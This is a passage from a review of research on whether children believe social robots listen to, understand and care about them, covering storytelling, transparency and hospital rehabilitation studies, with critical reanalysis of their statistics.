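| Rule | Minimum speech beforehand | How the speech must end | Silence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 1 second | Pitch rises or falls by at least 25% in the last 300 ms | 400 ms |
| Loudness | 0.5 seconds | Loudness rises or falls by at least 30% | 300 ms |
| Long speech | 1.5 seconds | Any way | 800 ms |
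| Long pause | 1 second | Any way | 1.7 seconds |

Under every rule, the robot also stays still if it has already responded within the past 1.3 seconds.

Suppose a girl pauses twice while saying, "My dog ate my sock, and then he was sick on the carpet in front of my grandma."

| Time | The girl | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.4 s | "My dog ate my sock", with her pitch rising 30% at the end and her loudness steady | Nothing |
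| 1.8 s | Has been silent for 400 ms | Responds (pitch rule) |
| 2.0–2.6 s | "and then", getting 40% quieter | Nothing |
| 2.9 s | Has been silent for 300 ms | Nothing: the loudness rule fits, but the last response was only 1.1 s ago |
| 3.0–5.6 s | "he was sick on the carpet in front of my grandma", in a level voice | Nothing |
| 6.4 s | Has been silent for 800 ms | Responds (long-speech rule) |

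Each response is one of 20 combinations of looking, leaning in, nodding, smiling, widening the eyes and making short sounds. To the girl, the robot seems to have reacted to the sock and then to her grandmother. But the robot would have responded at the same two moments if she had told the story in Finnish or recited nonsense with the same intonation and pauses. It also makes bigger, more excited movements when a child's voice is loud, so a child shouting about a painful injection could get the same reaction as one shouting about a goal.

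The rules are decent but far from perfect. Three adults listened to recordings of the stories and marked where they would have responded. The long-speech rule agreed with them 89.5% of the time, but the pitch rule agreed only 61.1% of the time. The robot also doesn't respond to the child's glances, although kindergarteners had responded to 70% of the storyteller's glances and only 57% of changes in pitch.

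### Fifteen stickers out of twenty

Park and colleagues recruited 23 children and analysed data from 20, with an average age of just over six. They excluded one four-year-old who didn't want to tell a story and two other children whose gaze they couldn't measure because the camera was out of focus.

Each child met two Tegas, robots with an animated face on a smartphone screen. An experimenter had told the child that these were baby Tegas who had fallen asleep, and that their favourite activity was listening to children's stories. The child woke them by stroking them, greeting them or announcing a story, and then talked for nearly 11 minutes on average. Neither robot had a hidden operator. One was contingent, meaning that it used the four rules to respond to what the child had just done. The other made the same kinds of movements and sounds about every 5.5 seconds, whatever the child was doing.

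The robots then went back to sleep, so that the child would not feel bad about discussing them. This precaution makes sense only if the researchers expected children to think an awake robot could hear them and might mind. Finally, each child gave a sticker to the robot they thought had listened better and been more interested in the story. Fifteen of the 20 chose the contingent robot.

If the children had chosen at random, the contingent robot would have received at least 15 of the 20 stickers about 2% of the time. A split this uneven in either direction would occur about 4% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.04. Park and colleagues report p = 0.0038 and do not name the test. Fisher's exact test gives 0.0038 if the 15 choices and the 5 choices are entered as results from two separate groups of 20 children. The reported figure may have come from this calculation, which counts every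 child twice.

The corrected result still favours the contingent robot, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 95% confidence interval for the share of children who would choose that robot runs from about 51% to 91%. Including the two children with blurred video could also have changed the result, since they could still have handed over a sticker. If both had chosen the random robot, the two-sided p-value would be 0.13.

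Children rated the two robots almost equally on how much each had enjoyed the story, giving the contingent robot an average of 4.63 out of 5 and the random one 4.53. They had just heard that listening to stories was the robots' favourite activity, so they may have been repeating what an adult told them. Both averages were also so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference. The sticker measure was more sensitive because each child had to pick one robot, but a forced choice can't show whether any child thought the other robot wasn't listening.

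The children's gaze partly supports the sticker results. While talking, they spent 18.5% of the session looking at the contingent robot and 14.6% looking at the random one. During pauses, they looked more at the random robot (25.0%) than the contingent one (17.4%). Over a story of average length, they looked at the contingent robot for roughly 25 seconds longer during speech, and at the random robot for about 50 seconds longer during silence. Park and colleagues think that the random robot's badly timed movements interrupted the children, who described it as "funny" and "shy". The difference during speech has a p-value of 0.049, from a test that again treats the looks at the two robots as if they came from different children.

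Gelsomini, Park and colleagues summarise the same work briefly in *Engaging Children as a Storyteller*, where they present it as a test of whether the timing of responses matters, as opposed to their frequency. They also write that children showed more positive emotion towards the contingent robot, but the full paper found no significant difference in positive emotion, and found that children's faces were livelier towards the random robot. The two robots also differed in more than the timing of their responses, because the random robot looked at the child at random moments and did not match its movements to the child's loudness. Any of these differences could explain how the children awarded their stickers.

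Four of the five children who preferred the random robot said it made fewer "mmm" sounds. Only half of the kindergarteners in the earlier recordings ever made such sounds while listening. A six-year-old telling a story may hear "mmm" as an interruption, even though an adult hears it as encouragement.

### Asking questions and sharing secrets

A robot can also show interest by asking about the child. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On sharing and caring* with 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child asked a NAO robot eight prepared questions, such as how old it was and whether it had brothers and sisters. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which stood still and did not greet the child, so that only its words could make it seem sociable.

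The researchers varied two things independently. For half of the children, NAO followed four of its answers with a question of its own, such as "And you? How old are you?", and gave a short neutral reply to whatever the child said. Separately, half of the children heard plain facts about NAO, while the rest heard confidences, in which NAO said that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction and introduced some remarks with "I usually don't talk about this, but...".

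| Average rating out of 5 | No questions | Questions | Facts | Confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in NAO | 3.85 | 4.09 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| NAO understands my thoughts | 3.06 | 3.34 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| NAO understands my feelings | 3.28 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Closeness to NAO | 3.49 | 3.55 | 3.54 | 3.50 |

The questions raised trust and the belief that NAO understood the child's thoughts. They had no clear effect on closeness or on the belief that NAO understood feelings. The only apparent effect of the confidences was to lower the belief that NAO understood feelings. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the robot shared too much too soon and failed to notice that this made children uncomfortable. That may be right, but the p-value is 0.044 in a study that ran 15 such tests, so chance is a serious possibility. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of the questions on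 the belief that NAO understood thoughts (p = 0.001).

Some children did not believe the robot's confidences. They pointed out that many other children were taking part in the same experiment, or that a robot can't decide what to tell people. These objections are sound, and they show that children aged seven to ten do not automatically accept what a robot says about its inner life.

Even the stronger result is small, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Conversations with questions also lasted longer, so extra time with the robot could explain part of it. The scale for understanding thoughts covers much more than listening. One of its four statements is "Nao knows what I'm thinking of, even though I don't tell." Asking a child's age, if anything, shows that the robot doesn't know it. Children may have rated NAO higher because it had some information about them, or because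 asking questions made it seem generally cleverer.

### Faces and gaze

*Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) studied whether children adjust to a robot's apparent feelings. In a pilot at a school in Paris, 22 children with an average age of eight made a necklace with QTRobot, a 63 cm humanoid with a face on a screen. When a child held up a bead, a hidden operator made the robot react happily or sadly with its face, its body or both. The child could then keep the bead or swap it. Each child did this 12 times.

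The happy trials are weak evidence, because a child who ignored the robot and kept every bead would have seemed to agree with it each time. After a sad reaction, though, children swapped the bead in 124 of 132 trials. Across happy and sad trials combined, children went along with the robot about equally often whether it used only its face (81 of 88 trials), only its body (81 of 88) or both (79 of 88).

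The children clearly understood the signal, but they may not have believed that the robot was sad. Zibetti and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been complying with a request, conforming, or keeping a pleasant game going. The researchers did not interview the children afterwards, so the experiment shows that a robot's expression can influence what a child does, but not that the child believes the robot feels anything.

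None of these experiments varied the robot's gaze alone. In the storytelling study, gaze changed along with timing and the size of movements. The Amsterdam robot stood still without blinking, yet children rated its understanding of their thoughts slightly above the middle of the scale. Children aged seven or older evidently do not need an attentive gaze to credit a robot with some understanding. It is less clear whether such a gaze makes a robot seem more attentive, particularly to preschoolers, who in an experiment described earlier did not take a robot's gaze as a sign of what it liked.

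### Remembering the last conversation

Luca's mother was moved that Robin remembered him, and memory ought to be one of the more persuasive signs that a robot is listening. A robot that brings up what a child said last week seems to have heard it, understood it and thought it worth keeping. In their earlier review of research on child–robot relationships, van Straten and colleagues found two studies suggesting that references to earlier conversations made children see a robot as more humanlike. But the review also found that such references did not affect trust, and that children may take a good memory as a sign of advanced technology, which is sensible, since phones also store names.

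Memory can also backfire. In one study in the review, children reacted badly when a robot brought up information it was not supposed to know. This is a risk on a ward, where staff can enter details about a patient. A boy who told a nurse that he was frightened of the scanner may not like hearing about it from the robot, and he would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the robot had been listening.

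### Mistakes, interruptions and delays

The evidence is mixed on whether a robot seems less like a listener when it fails to give well-timed responses. The review found that more responsive robots tended to seem more humanlike and more supportive, but the finding on humanlikeness rests on two studies that disagreed about whether responsiveness also made the robot seem more intelligent. In another study, children treated a robot as a social agent even when it did not respond to them at all.

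In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) made a robot fail on purpose. Simon, a simple robot that moves on two axes and talks through a speaker, asked 59 children aged 8 to 10 at schools in Portugal about some videos. With half the children, it moved on to the next question before they had finished answering. The researchers had usable recordings of 25 of the interrupted children. Of these, 21 answered the new question and only two carried on with what they had been saying.

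Simon then told every child to ask it to call the researcher. When the child did so, it replied "Sorry I do not understand" three times before agreeing. Children repeated themselves, spoke more slowly, moved closer or added "please". They went from confused to frustrated, and more of them began to look for the researcher instead. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment rarely sought outside help.

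Yet the children's ratings of Simon did not change significantly on any of five questions, which included how well it knew how to talk with them and how much they trusted it. Parreira and colleagues conclude that children have flexible expectations of robots. They cite a study in which only 20% of children said that a robot's errors annoyed them, while the rest accepted that it was still learning. But the ratings may instead have stayed stable because, from the child's point of view, Simon eventually succeeded. It said that it would call the researcher, who then came in before the children filled in the second questionnaire. The episode took only 36 seconds on average, and nobody asked the children whether Simon had understood.

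The children's behaviour is probably the better evidence. Children who spoke slowly and moved closer, as people do for a listener who hears badly, apparently still thought that Simon could hear and perhaps understand. Some went to find an adult, which showed that they did not depend on the robot. A sick child who did the same would be safe even while believing that the robot usually understands.

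Repeated failures at home had a greater effect. Antony and colleagues asked the children in their study how well ELLA, the storytelling robot, understood them. Four gave it 5 out of 5, one gave it 4, and two gave it 3, mentioning times when it had misunderstood them. Andrew, a four-year-old with a speech delay, gave it 1. He said he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me." The robot's logs recorded a speech recognition error when he asked for another story. Andrew had interpreted a microphone or software fault as a lack of interest in him, and it changed his belief about whether the robot cared. Speech recognisers fail most often with children who have speech difficulties, so these children could easily be the ones who most often draw the same conclusion.

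Other families adapted to ELLA. Children spoke louder and in fuller sentences, and parents hushed siblings or moved the robot to a quieter room. Sometimes a child seemed to think ELLA could do much more than it could. When Sarah, also four, ran off to fetch her toy axolotl, she called back to ask the robot to wait and not go to sleep. ELLA carried on with its questions about the story and was defining the word "gumption" when she returned and showed it the toy.

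ELLA sometimes replied too late to keep a conversation going, but Antony and colleagues did not vary the delay, so its effect on what children believed is unknown. The storytelling study with the two Tegas comes closest to testing delay. The contingent robot responded between 0.3 and 1.7 seconds after the child fell silent. At any given moment, the random robot's next response was on average about three seconds away, and it could come in the middle of a word. Children preferred the quicker and better-timed robot.

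### Robots that run on language models

In *Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning*, Wright, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a robot talked about itself. The study included 52 pupils aged 9 and 10 at three Chicago schools. Misty II, a small robot running Google's Gemini language model, gave 35 of them four lessons on solving problems with other people. The other 17 had no robot lessons.

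With 17 of the pupils, the robot spoke as a character with friends and emotions, and told the stories in the lesson as things that had happened to it. With the other 18, it told the same stories about other people and said that it had no feelings, friends or life outside the study. The voice, movements, lesson plan and memory were the same in both versions. The software summarised each lesson so that the robot could bring up the child's name and earlier remarks in the next one.

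| What pupils said about the robot | Robot as a character | Factual robot |
|---|---|---|
| How much it has feelings (0–3) | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| How much it knows what it is (0–3) | 1.59 | 2.39 |
| Whether it has friends | 14 of 17 said yes | 15 of 18 said maybe |

What the robot said about itself had a large effect on whether pupils thought it had feelings, but those who met the character still gave it an average score of only about 1 out of 3 for having them. Pupils who met the factual robot mostly said that "maybe" it had friends, although it had told them it had none. Children at this age seem to treat what a robot says about itself as inconclusive evidence.

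Pupils did not feel closer to the robot with feelings or enjoy it more. At the end of each lesson, the robot invited them to share a personal experience, and the two groups did not differ clearly in how many words they used or how much personal detail they gave. Wright and colleagues had planned for 111 pupils but got fewer than half that number, so they could have missed a modest difference. A researcher also stayed within earshot, which may have discouraged pupils in both groups from confiding in the robot. Still, the result is some evidence against giving a robot feelings to get children to open up.

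Wright and colleagues asked whether the robot had feelings, had a purpose, thought for itself and knew what it was, but they did not ask directly about listening or whether the robot understood what the child had said. Both robots gave relevant replies and remembered earlier lessons, so both groups had good reason to think that the robot understood them. Even the factual robot said that it had learned about emotions partly by "listening to people chat".

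Research on chatbots points to a similar split between thinking and feeling. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children judged a virtual AI called SmartBot to be about as able as a human to think for itself and make decisions, but much less able to experience things. Their answers did not vary with age. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of chatbots that run on large language models, identifies supportive companionship as one of four things that lead children to see these programs as humanlike. This companionship includes encouragement, jokes and replies that reflect the child's feelings back. Wright and colleagues' work with a factual robot suggests that a program can offer some of this support without claiming to feel anything. For example, it can tell a child "that sounds frustrating" without adding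 that it gets frustrated too.

### Which kinds of listening the cues affect

These experiments barely tested children's belief that a robot detects sound, because the robots usually gave them reason to believe this at the start. Both Tegas woke up when the child spoke or touched them, and Simon began by asking each child's name. Children's louder, slower speech after errors suggests that they still believed the robot detected sound and thought it just needed a clearer signal.

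Timing probably affects the belief that the robot is attending. The sticker test is the best evidence, despite its weaker p-value, and children's gaze during speech also supports it. Questions seem to affect the belief that the robot understands, although the Amsterdam scale measured understanding of thoughts more than of words. What the robot said about itself affected the belief that it cares much more than the timing of its nods did. In Chicago, its claims about feelings shifted ratings by nearly a third of the scale, whereas timing barely changed ratings of how much the Tegas enjoyed a story. The comparison is rough, since the children differed in age and the Tegas had been introduced as keen listeners. Andrew's case shows that a child can infer indifference from a single missed request.

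The important distinction is between attending to a story and understanding it. A person who nods at the right moments has usually understood the story, but the contingent Tega nodded at the right moments without understanding any of it. Park and colleagues did not ask the children whether either robot could have retold their story, so nobody knows how many of the 15 who gave the contingent robot a sticker thought that it could.

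## Experiments that change what children are told

In Chicago, what the robot said about itself strongly affected whether pupils thought it had feelings. Children also learn about robots from adults. A nurse who introduces a robot can explain what it is and what it can't do. Researchers can test the effect of this explanation by changing it while keeping the robot's behaviour the same.

Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, varied what children at six Dutch primary schools were told about a robot, and analysed answers from 144 children aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot, NAO, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she used the interruptions to explain what NAO lacked,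 covering intelligence, self-consciousness, an identity of its own, emotions and an understanding of other people. These topics came from philosophical work on what a machine would need to count as a person. With the other half, she talked for just as long about something else.

| What NAO was doing | Explanation | Unrelated remark |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the child's favourite colour | Robots are machines and have no favourites | There are more colours than you could ever list |
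| Saying that people are happy when they win | NAO is plastic and wires and feels nothing | People wear orange to watch the Dutch football team |
| Telling a story | Someone put the story in its computer, and it can't react to whatever you happen to say | Fairy tales often have dragons and witches |
| Asking about fries and pancakes | Try answering "pizza": it only has sentences about the other two | Hardly anybody likes pea soup |
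| Talking about what others think of you | I've turned it round, and it doesn't know that it is facing the wrong way | In some contests, judges pick the winner |

Two of these explanations deal directly with listening, because children were told that NAO doesn't understand what they say. In the last of the 14, children were told that NAO didn't even know they were there. None of the explanations covered whether NAO could detect sound. Some were also demonstrations, such as NAO talking to a wall, which gave children evidence beyond an adult's word.

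The children then rated statements about NAO from 1 to 5. The last column below gives partial eta squared, which here is the share of the variation in children's scores that the explanations account for.

| Average rating out of 5 | Unrelated remarks | Explanations | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism: NAO thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Anthropomorphism: NAO is a kind of person, not a fake or a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
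| Animacy: NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Perceived similarity: NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Trust in NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| Social presence: it felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Closeness to NAO | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

The biggest effect was on an anthropomorphism scale that partly tested whether the children remembered what they had been told. One of its statements was "Nao can think for itself", and the experimenter had just told them that robots can't think on their own. Van Straten and colleagues saw this problem and used the other anthropomorphism scale as a check, but it includes "Nao is like a machine", which the experimenter had also told them. The result for animacy is more convincing because the experimenter never said that NAO wasn't alive. The children seem to have worked that out for themselves.

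However, even after an adult had repeatedly called NAO a machine, children who heard the explanations placed it closer to the middle than to the machine end of a line from 1 (a human) to 9 (a machine). They put it at 6.0, compared with 5.0 for the other children.

The explanations were not perfectly honest either. The experimenter said that the computer inside NAO determined everything it did, but an assistant in the same room was operating it. NAO's face-tracking software was following the child's face, whether or not that counts as "knowing" that anybody was there. The script is also out of date. A robot that runs on a language model could talk about pizza, and it would be false to tell a child that it can't react to what they say.

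### Explaining the machine or the mind

Earlier attempts to correct children's beliefs had much less effect. Van Straten and colleagues describe a study by Sherry Turkle and colleagues in which children played with a robot, heard about its technology and then controlled it themselves. This did not reduce their sense of companionship with it. In another study, by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children saw someone program a robot and learned how it worked, but still said it had feelings and free will.

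Van Straten and colleagues think these studies explained the wrong thing to children. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so hearing about motors and programs gives them no reason to doubt that it has a mind. Similarly, learning about neurons doesn't persuade adults that their friends have no feelings.

This is plausible but untested. No experiment here gave one group mechanical information and another group psychological information, and the Dutch script mixed the two. The Dutch study also repeated its message 14 times and used graded scales, whereas Turkle's team asked open-ended questions and Bumby and Dautenhahn held group discussions. Any of these differences could explain why the Dutch children changed their minds.

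A third study that van Straten and colleagues count among the failures barely tested honest information. For *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues (2016) recruited 22 children aged 3 to 7 around Boston to play with Tega, a robot operated by a hidden person. An experimenter introduced Tega to some children as a friend, with lines such as "You two are going to play a game together." With the others, she called it "it" and "the robot". The children's answers to questions about Tega did not differ between the groups. Overall, 74% said that it could think, 70% that it could be sad, and every child who answered said that it could be happy. But the experimenter never told the second group that Tega couldn't think or feel happy or sad. If anything, her line "the robot will give you directions" suggested that it was clever enough to be in charge.

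A longer programme lowered children's belief that robots can act for themselves, but not their belief that robots have emotions. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A child-robot theater afterschool program*, ran weekly one-hour sessions for nine weeks at a primary school in Virginia with many low-income pupils. Children aged 6 to 10 programmed robots, heard a NAO robot lecture on what robots can and can't do, and put on a play with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average rating of robots' ability to make decisions and act for themselves fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Their rating of robots' emotions went from 0.71 to 0.79, which was not a significant change. Before the programme, children said that a robot should "do whatever I say". Afterwards, some said that robots could be embarrassed or feel loved, and that they didn't want to be mean to robots.

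The fall in agency is less certain than it looks. Dong and colleagues interviewed 16 children before the programme and 11 afterwards, but analysed 21 at both points by filling the gaps with averages. More than a third of the scores were therefore not real answers, and this method makes results look more precise than they are. The study also had no comparison group. It is easier to explain why the children still attributed emotions to robots, because every week they heard a story in which Milo, NAO and Pepper went trick-or-treating and felt frightened, disappointed and relieved. The same adults taught them that people program robots and that these robots have feelings. A patient who helps to program a hospital robot, as one girl did with MEDi, could easily come away with both ideas.

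### Letting children see the operator

Adults can also show a child who is controlling the robot. *You made him be alive* (Cameron, Fernando and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 72 children aged 4 and over at university open events. Some rated the robot Zeno before it had moved. Others first saw it make a happy face and a sad one, either after the experimenter pressed a button on its chest or seemingly by itself, while someone secretly controlled it from a laptop. The children rated Zeno on a scale from machine to person, with zero for an even mix and negative scores for more like a machine.

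| Average rating | Had not moved | Seemed to move by itself | Experimenter pressed a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 6 and under | 0.88 | 0.24 | −0.70 |
| Over 6 | −0.67 | −0.17 | −0.43 |

The younger children saw Zeno as more like a machine only when they watched an adult operate it. The older children's ratings didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Only about a dozen younger children saw each version, and the p-value for the difference between the age groups' reactions is 0.04, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. But Cameron and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Somanader and colleagues, in which children aged 4 and 5 attributed fewer properties of living things to a mechanical-looking robot when they learned that a person controlled it.

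The Amsterdam group's *The wizard and I* (2022) suggests that showing the operator is useful with older children too, not only with small ones. In theanthropomorphism experiment, 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a NAO robot whose operator was either revealed or hidden. Those who knew about the operator thought that NAO was less autonomous and less humanlike. This result may differ from the previous one because of what the children found out. Most eight-year-olds probably assume that a robot has buttons, so they learn little from seeing someone press one. They may be much more surprised to learn that a person is controlling the robot while it talks with them.

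Knowing about the operator did not change how alive NAO seemed to the children, how much it felt like company, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. The experiment also varied whether NAO described itself. When it did, children saw it as less similar to themselves, but their closeness and trust did not change.

The test closest to a clinical setting is a University of Twente student thesis, *The Illusion of an autonomous social robot in a therapy setting*, which notes that therapists prefer a robot with a visible operator. It found that seeing the operator made no difference to how children aged 6 to 9 talked about a storytelling robot. But the study included only 12 children, one of them autistic, so it could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

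Most honest explanations tell children that less listening is going on than they thought, but revealing a robot's human operator tells them that somebody is listening and who it is. In *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots*, Kory Westlund and Breazeal proposed studying how young children understand an operator's control of a robot.

### A robot that understands but doesn't care

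Children could also be told that a robot listens in one way but not another. This requires them to distinguish between a robot's capacities, and Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, tested whether they do. In the clearest of their three studies, 96 children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. An experimenter said that the first could understand things with its mind, such as remembering and making choices. The second could feel things in its heart, such as love and sadness. The third could feel hunger and pain in its body, and the fourth could do none of these things. She also said what each robot could not do, then checked the children's understanding and corrected any mistakes.

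| Average rating (0–3) | None | Mind | Heart | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart it is | 0.79 | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| How nice it is | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 |
| Would like to learn from it | 0.99 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| Would like to be its friend | 1.27 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 |
| How similar it is to children | 0.52 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 |

A few sentences of description made identical robots seem clever or kind. In another of the studies, children also used the descriptions to decide which robot to believe. From about age seven and a half, they accepted the mind robot's name for an unfamiliar object more often than the heart robot's. But they followed the two robots equally often when deciding how many stickers to give to children who had none.

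This is encouraging for anyone who wants to tell a child that a robot can work out an answer but won't be sad about bad news, though the explanation may not work with the youngest children. Children rated the mind robot as clearly smarter than the heart robot, and the heart robot as clearly nicer, only from about age seven. Six-year-olds could say, sometimes after a correction, that the heart robot couldn't understand things, but they didn't rate it as clearly less smart.

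The children judged pictures, and a real robot that chats and nods might override what they were told about it. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also left hearing out of the mind robot's description, because children may think of it as a bodily ability. How children would take "it can hear you but doesn't understand you" is therefore still unknown, although it would accurately describe many hospital robots.

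### What honesty costs the friendship

Staff may worry that a truthful explanation will ruin a friendship that helps a child through treatment. The Dutch school study is somewhat reassuring because closeness did not fall significantly. Van Straten and colleagues note that children of this age also feel close to television characters, pets, toys and imaginary companions, so they evidently don't need a friend to be human or even alive.

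But the study could have missed a modest loss of closeness. Closeness was 0.14 points lower among children who heard the explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 0.1 to a fall of about 0.4. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a larger experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10, the robot itself told some of the children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. This explanation lowered both closeness and trust.

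The results may differ because the sample was larger or because of who was speaking. Children could well be more hurt when a robot they see as a new friend says it has no feelings than when an adult tells them so. In the school study, van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter give the explanation because people find a human more credible and because a robot that explains its own limits seems self-aware. Nobody has yet compared the same explanation given by a robot and by an adult.

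The statistics in *Transparent robots* suggest that children felt less close to the robot because they saw it as less humanlike. If so, better wording can't prevent this loss of closeness, since the explanation is meant to make the robot seem less humanlike. But the researchers varied the explanation, not the belief, so children who felt less close for some other reason might have rated the robot as less humanlike as a result. The small Chicago experiment is evidence against a large loss, because pupils there felt no less close to the factual robot.

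Trust fell by 0.44 points in the school study, to a still high 3.89 out of 5. The fall was larger than the 0.24 points that van Straten and colleagues gained at the science museum by having NAO ask questions. The scale measures whether children think NAO is honest and can keep a secret. A child who has just learned that NAO is a computer has good reason to be less sure that it can keep one, so lower trust may be an improvement. Van Straten and colleagues suggest another possibility, that children thought NAO had been hiding what the adult then revealed. That would be a reason to explain the robot before it starts talking, when it has said nothing that the explanation could contradict.

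The available evidence suggests that telling children the truth about a robot has a modest downside. Children who heard the truth did not stop liking the robot in any of these experiments.

### Knowing and responding

A child can correctly say that a robot doesn't understand, then ask it a question and wait for the answer. The Dutch results were similar. Children who heard the explanations gave NAO only 1.60 out of 5 for thinking, choosing and having emotions, but 3.46 for the feeling of being with a person. The second score measures an impression, and people often keep impressions they know are wrong, just as they flinch at a film they know is fiction.

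A child who waits for NAO to reply may still remember and accept the explanation they were given. Children practise taking turns in every conversation, so they may wait out of habit, probably without thinking about what robots are. When an adult asks whether NAO can think, the question also reminds the child of what adults have said about it, but nothing does so when NAO asks about a favourite colour. Waiting may also be sensible, because NAO usually does speak next. People wait for a lift after pressing the button without believing that the lift understood them.

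There is little evidence about how informed children behave. Kory Westlund and colleagues found no difference between their two groups in talking, smiling or saying goodbye to Tega, but the groups did differ in gaze. While looking at odd pictures with Tega, children in the machine group looked at it 46% of the time and those in the friend group 34%. During the robot's last full turn in a sorting game, the machine group looked at it less than the friend group did, 20% of the time compared with 49%. The researchers suggest that gaze may reveal views of the robot that children aren't conscious of. The two results could also be due to chance, because they point in opposite directions, each has a p-value of about 0.04, and they were picked from a large number of comparisons.

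More than half of the parents whose children had met Tega as a friend said, without prompting, that their child was less shy or more talkative than usual. None of the other parents did, but the recordings don't show the friend group talking more. The study couldn't have revealed a gap between knowledge and behaviour, because the introductions did not change what children said they believed. The Dutch school study did change those stated beliefs, but it recorded only what children said.

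Some experiments with adults suggest that explanations can affect even automatic behaviour. Kory Westlund and colleagues cite one in which people worked beside a humanoid robot on a task that people do faster with a partner than alone. They were faster when they had heard that the robot was an intelligent agent than when they had heard that it merely followed commands. A similar test for children would be easy to run. NAO could ask a question and then go silent, and researchers could time how long children wait before turning to an adult, with and without the explanations. If both groups waited equally long, staff could not assume that a child who gives the right answer about a robot will also act on it.

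### Whether a correction lasts

The Dutch children answered their questionnaire straight after meeting NAO. Once every child had taken part, van Straten and colleagues rightly gave the whole class the explanations, but this left no uninformed group to compare with a month later. A child in hospital might hear one explanation on the first day and then see the robot for weeks. Each well-timed nod would give the child a little more reason to doubt the explanation, and nobody would be there to repeat each time that the robot felt nothing.

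The person explaining would usually be different too. In these experiments, the information came from a researcher the children hardly knew or from the robot itself. A parent or favourite nurse might be more persuasive, but could also undo the correction by saying the next morning that the robot had missed the child.

The experiments provide almost no evidence about patients, apart from the one autistic child in the Twente thesis. Van Straten and colleagues left three autistic children out of their main analysis, although including them did not change the results. They suspect that children may see a healthcare robot as less of a social companion, in which case an explanation might affect closeness differently. If loneliness makes a robot seem more humanlike, as the three-factor account predicts, some patients may also be harder to persuade than healthy pupils.

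## Patients and staff in rehabilitation and hospital wards

Hospitals have used social robots with children for more than a decade, but researchers have seldom asked patients whether they think the robot is listening. Researchers have usually asked whether children enjoyed the robot, or asked parents and staff what good it did. The evidence on belief consists of a few questionnaire items, remarks that staff remember, and some observations of how children behaved. These kinds of evidence need to be kept separate, because a nurse who says that a child trusts a robot is giving the nurse's own impression.

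### Asking children whether the robot can hear

Pulido, González and colleagues (2017) asked the question directly in *Evaluating the Child-Robot Interaction of the NAOTherapist Platform in Pediatric Rehabilitation*. In NAOTherapist, a NAO robot leads arm exercises for children with cerebral palsy or arm nerves injured at birth. NAO holds a pose and the child copies it. A depth camera tracks the child's shoulders and elbows, and NAO's eyes change from red to green as the pose gets closer. If the pose is wrong, NAO says so and twists the wrist of the arm that needs correcting. If it is still wrong, NAO copies the child's mistake and shows how to move from it to the right pose.

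NAO therefore responded closely to what children did, but it had no speech recognition, so it could not respond to anything they said. It still asked them how they were, and they usually answered, sometimes shyly.

Pulido and colleagues tried the system with 117 healthy schoolchildren aged 5 to 9, in sessions of about five minutes, and then gave them a questionnaire. (The paper's appendix numbers the questions differently from its main text, which the figures below follow.)

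| Question about the robot | Average answer (0 = no, 1 = yes) |
|---|---|
| Did it enjoy playing with you? | 0.97 |
| Can it see you? | 0.95 |
| Can it hear you? | 0.84 |
| Does it have feelings? | 0.67 |
| Is it alive? | 0.58 |

Most of the children thought that NAO could hear them, which surprised the researchers. The mistake was reasonable, because NAO talked, asked a question and reacted within seconds to a badly placed elbow. This was good evidence that it was paying attention, and children had little reason to suspect that it could see them but not hear them. They also had few chances to find out. In videos of 50 of the children, they spoke or gestured to NAO for about 23% of the first greeting and 19% of the goodbye, but only 2% of the warm-up exercise. A greeting is a poor test of hearing because the response to "hello" is much the same whether or not it was heard.

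Three patients at a hospital in Seville, all boys aged seven to nine, then did sessions of about 15 minutes. They said that NAO wasn't alive but had "some feelings". Pulido and colleagues write that the longer session gave the patients more time to realise that NAO couldn't hear them. If so, children may quickly stop believing that a robot can hear them when it gives no sign of hearing, which would be reassuring for wards where they see the same robot for weeks.

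But the patients differed from the schoolchildren in other ways. Adults explained the questions to them, which could have influenced their answers. The patients also needed far more corrections, and all three said that NAO talked too much. When a robot keeps telling a tired child to lift his arm, whatever he says, the child has fairly clear evidence that it isn't listening to him.

*THERAPIST* (Calderita, Manso and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier Spanish robot that could process speech. It tried to touch a marker that the child moved out of reach. It also asked children about their favourite football team, chose its replies from a database and asked them to repeat anything it couldn't process. In five test sessions it correctly recognised 190 of 237 words (80%), all on topics it was set up to handle. An observer rated how well it understood the children at 4.2 out of 5.

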